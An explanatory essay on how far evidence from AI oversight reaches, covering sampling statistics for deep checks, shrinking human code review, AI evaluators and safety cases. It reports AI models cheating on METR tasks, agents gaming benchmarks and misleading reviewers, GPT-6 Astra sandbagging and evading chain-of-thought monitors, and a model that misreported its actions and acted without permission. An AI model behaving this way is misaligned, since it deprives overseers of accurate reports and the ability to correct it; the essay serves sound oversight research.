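A company whose coding assistant has a perfect record might claim that a particular program is correct, that the assistant passed a certain test, that reviewers found no failure in some number of deep checks, or that the assistant is safe even where nobody can judge its work. In a *deep check*, evaluators spend as much time and use as many tools as they can on a single output. The record shows only that the assistant passed its tests, but people often take it to show that the assistant is safe in general.

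| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "The output is correct" | An evaluator who can judge this output, a certificate, or a result that people can observe | Whether the next output will be correct |
| "It passed test T" | A record of the test and the scoring rules | Whether T measures what people care about |
| "We found no failure in *n* deep checks" | A random choice of outputs, and an estimate of how many failures a check catches | Outputs that the checks cannot judge |
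| "The system is safe beyond our reach" | Reasons to think it behaves there as it does where people can judge it | Whether those reasons are good enough |

A system's claim that its output is correct is poor evidence that it is. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites a test with impossible coding tasks, in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have finished.

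Passing a test is also weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and then restored limited access. The new evaluations cover the failures that people noticed, but the model may still fail in other ways.

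### Twenty-nine clean checks

Suppose 10% of a system's outputs are bad, and a deep check always detects a bad one. The probability that *n* random checks find nothing is

$$0.9^n$$

If 10% of a system's outputs are bad, the probability that a random sample contains no bad outputs is 5.2% for 28 checks and 4.7% for 29. An overseer who sees 29 clean checks can therefore reject, at the usual 5% level, the hypothesis that at least 10% of the outputs are bad. She would need 299 clean checks to reject a rate of 1% or more. Twenty-nine clean checks are very weak evidence against rare failures, since a system with one bad output in 1,000 would pass all of them 97% of the time.

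The result also doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 10%, because that probability depends on what she believed beforehand. If she thought the rate was either 5% or 10%, with equal probability, she should now give 10% a probability of about 17%.

The overseer should choose the outputs at random after the system has produced them, so that nobody can prepare the sample. Her result then applies to that batch, but it may not apply to next month's, because users may ask for different things or the developer may have replaced the model. If a check catches only half of the bad outputs, she needs 59 clean checks instead of 29 to support the same claim.

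None of this helps with outputs that overseers cannot judge even with a deep check. Suppose a system makes 1,000 treatment recommendations, and doctors can judge 700 of them given enough time. They check 29 of the 700 and find nothing wrong, which is evidence that fewer than 70 of the 700 are bad. The doctors cannot judge the other 300, all of which could be bad, so this result is compatible with as many as 369 bad recommendations in total. If the doctors checked all 700 and found no errors, this upper limit would fall to 300, and no further checks of this kind could lower it.

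A hospital can easily hide this gap by accident. If doctors draw their sample from all 1,000 recommendations and write "no error found" whenever they can't judge one, about nine of their 29 clean results will be for recommendations they couldn't judge. They need a third verdict, "could not judge", and the hospital should publish how often they use it. The 300 recommendations that doctors can't judge may also be worse than the other 700. Perhaps those patients are harder to treat, and the system may make more mistakes with them too.

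### A test that has become too easy

A test can also run out of tasks that are hard enough. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If a model completes nearly all the tasks, its score does not show whether its horizon is 50 hours or 500.

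Cheating made the problem worse in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had a higher detected rate of cheating than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. The estimate depends heavily on how METR treats these attempts:

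| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the middle interval is about five and a half years of full-time work. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does what the task asks, but it may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the work properly. Discarding those attempts avoids assuming that the model could not have done the work, but it leaves no data for several of the long tasks that METR most needs.

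METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that its abilities were not far beyond those of existing models. The inference is reasonable but indirect. OpenAI supplied the scores, and the trend alone cannot show whether a new model departs from it. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

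Longer tasks would raise the ceiling, but one person would need more than eight years to complete a hundred month-long tasks, and somebody would still have to check whether the model had cheated on them.

### More code than people can review

People's ability to evaluate work depends on how much time they have, so they can lose it even when the work gets no harder. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before the company adopts it.

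The average developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% of pull requests were labelled AI-written. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| A human review that includes a comment | 39% | 21% |
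| Only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |

For every 100 pull requests the company had before the change, 11 had no human review. Over the same length of time afterwards, it had 310, and about 99 had no human review.

The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, and developers did not open an unusual number of bug fixes after AI-written changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss some defects, incidents and maintenance problems. A company reverses a change only after someone has noticed a problem, so a hidden security flaw would not show up in the figures. Approval without comment is also hard to interpret, because the reviewer may have read the code carefully or barely looked at it.

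Less detailed data from elsewhere suggest a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. That gap disappears after weighting by contributor. Among "fleet operators", contributors who show stronger signs of automation, the human review rate fell below 30%. But this group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so AI can explain only part of the difference.

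In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers describe fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. At least one company, StrongDM, instructs its agents that people must not review the code. StrongDM can still claim that its code passed its tests, but not that a person found no fault in it.

### Using only outputs that people can check

The simplest response is to use an output only if someone can check it. This rule still allows many outputs, including machine-checked proofs, programs that meet a complete specification, and designs that engineers can test on a small scale. It also protects people from errors they could never discover themselves. The company that He and colleagues studied could have followed it by accepting no more changes than its reviewers had time to read, but it would have taken longer to reach its target.

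The rule leads to worse outcomes when the system is better than its evaluators. Suppose the doctors refuse all 300 recommendations that they cannot judge and choose treatments themselves, which work for 60% of these patients. The refusal results in 90 fewer successful treatments if the system's choices would have worked for 90% of the patients, and 60 more if they would have worked for only 40%. The doctors can't tell which is true by studying the recommendations, but they could find out with a randomised trial.

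A sensible version of the rule would therefore count an output as checkable if people can observe its results in a trial that does limited harm. It would remain strict about irreversible decisions and about drugs whose side effects take decades to appear. It would also have to apply to competitors, since otherwise a careful company may lose business to one that skips the checks.

### Letting AI systems evaluate AI systems

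Companies can also evaluate more by having AI systems do part of the work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten faults in small language models, such as deception and flattery. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes, saw the benchmark scores and proposed another.

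For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For the seven faults on which human researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the human researchers received $150.

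The several checks on the agents were not fully independent. Claude Opus 4.8 also ran the monitor that approved each method, and it made the final decision on suspected cheating. A model may well overlook tricks that another copy of itself considers acceptable. Opus 4.8 confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, while some had copied the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the reviewer. The true number of cases would be about 49 if the monitoring caught 80% of the cheating, and about 195 if it caught 20%.

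Chen and colleagues had protection that didn't rely on the monitor's judgement. The operating system kept the agents from accessing the unseen benchmark, so they could not get access with a convincing excuse. The researchers also note that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection, and that the results may not extend to research whose success no benchmark can measure.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had spent about 60 hours choosing data to raise the score on that same audit, so the 65% is stronger evidence of how the trained model performs on the audit than of how safe it is in general.

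Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, explain why AI help could mislead people even if no AI system deliberately deceives them. They consider tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. If training rewards what reviewers approve, the remaining errors will be mostly ones that reviewers miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested.

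They also worry about how people combine evidence. Suppose each of five tests has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it about 0.03% of the time. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests share a blind spot and all miss the model, and that otherwise each test independently has a one in nine chance of missing it. Each test still misses the model 20% of the time, but all five miss it about 10% of the time. Someone who thought the model had a 50% chance of being dangerous should lower this to about 9% after it passes all five tests, but would lower it to about 0.03% if they wrongly assumed independence.

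Overseers can partly measure how often different judges miss the same faults by planting known ones. But they can only plant faults that somebody knows how to make, so judges may do better on these than on the faults that matter. Using models from several companies as judges may somewhat reduce the overlap in what they miss.

Bowkis and colleagues don't conclude that AI help is useless. Many sciences correct their errors because experiments fail and people try again, but wrongly judging a very capable system to be safe might do great harm before anyone corrects the mistake, so they want agents that do this kind of work reliably the first time. AI help looks much safer for finding faults that people can then confirm than for certifying that no faults remain, because a false alarm only wastes some time.

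### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. An overseer who can't judge a long program may still notice a sentence in which the model plans to cheat. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Reading this reasoning has already proved useful in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where one agent justified resubmitting the same model by writing that it was "just a lottery".

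A confession in a model's chain of thought is strong evidence of cheating, but the absence of one may mean little. Suppose honest models never confess. If cheating models confess 90% of the time, an honest model is 10 times as likely as a cheating one to produce a chain of thought without a confession. If cheating models confess only half the time, an honest model is just twice as likely to do so.

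This ratio seems to have worsened with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model in September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text, which suggests that Astra could evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

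OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Fewer flags could mean less misbehaviour or worse detection. If Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitors caught 80 cases, 40 flags for Astra could mean 50 cases at the same detection rate, or 100 cases at half that rate. OpenAI saw the evasion mostly when it told the model to evade, so this is only weak evidence that Astra hid anything in ordinary use. The model card's more general finding of a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, is harder to dismiss. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, the standard evaluations show a decline too.

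METR had anticipated this difficulty in June. It found the visible faults of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, because they suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse ones, and said that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer. That worry can be tested in principle. If a model shows fewer faults because it has improved, monitors should still catch planted misbehaviour as often as before, but if it has learned to hide its faults, they should catch less. METR thinks that ruling out hidden faults would require deep access to a company's internal systems, which outside evaluators don't normally have.

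Developers can make the problem better or worse. If they penalise a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, it may learn to leave out its plans and carry them out anyway. A model's design also affects how much of its reasoning people can read. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's looped architecture, which lets the model repeat internal calculations without writing anything down. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people can't read any of a model's reasoning.

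By December, OpenAI was proposing common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company wants the criteria for crossing the first limit to focus on monitorability, because it finds that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. It would base the limits mainly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. The proposal at least ties permission to build stronger systems to people's ability to oversee them, but it leaves open who would enforce the limits.

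### What a safety case could establish

Oversight claims usually have to be combined before anyone can act on them. Companies in aviation and nuclear power combine their claims in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats a system as safe enough if it does not pose unacceptable risk, so somebody first has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

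OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation. Its guidelines cover this stage of training, not the later use of a model, as The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also recommend tracking whether models recognise tests, and hiding the chain of thought from the automated graders that score a model during training.

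The Chinese article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes how people would review a case. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders then examine the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to verify the argument. If a new problem might invalidate the argument, this triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

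Here is an invented safety case for the coding assistant:

- P1. Reviewers found no flaw in 299 random deep checks.
- P2. Monitors caught 95 of 100 planted flaws.
- P3. The assistant behaves the same whether or not it is under test.
- P4. Flaws that reviewers cannot judge are about as rare, and as easy for monitors to catch, as those they can.
- C. Serious flaws are rare in all the assistant's code.

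Reviewers can establish P1 and P2 by doing the work and keeping honest records. Tests of whether the system recognises when it is being tested give P3 some support. P4 is the claim that the system is safe where reviewers cannot evaluate its behaviour, and neither the 299 checks nor the planted flaws provide direct evidence for it. Stand-in experiments could make P4 more plausible, as could a monitor that has caught flaws which reviewers confirmed only months later. The safety case could then establish that, if P4 holds, serious flaws are rare. This conditional conclusion shows a dissenter which premise to attack, which a bare statement that the assistant is safe would not do.

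Even when people can evaluate the outputs, they need a very large number of checks if a single failure could be catastrophic. To reject a failure rate of one in a million by deep checks alone, they would need about three million checks that found no failures. Aircraft makers can draw on decades of flights and on tests of individual parts, but AI developers often replace a model within months, and OpenAI expects new complexity at each level of capability. A safety case for AI will therefore rest more on judgement than one for an aircraft, and the dissenter and the leaders with vetoes can only object to weaknesses they can recognise.

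By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, and it had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned successor to Astra. Thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. A model could therefore do badly on these tests, and OpenAI acted on the result. The tests revealed the model's dishonesty because somebody could compare what it reported with what it had done.
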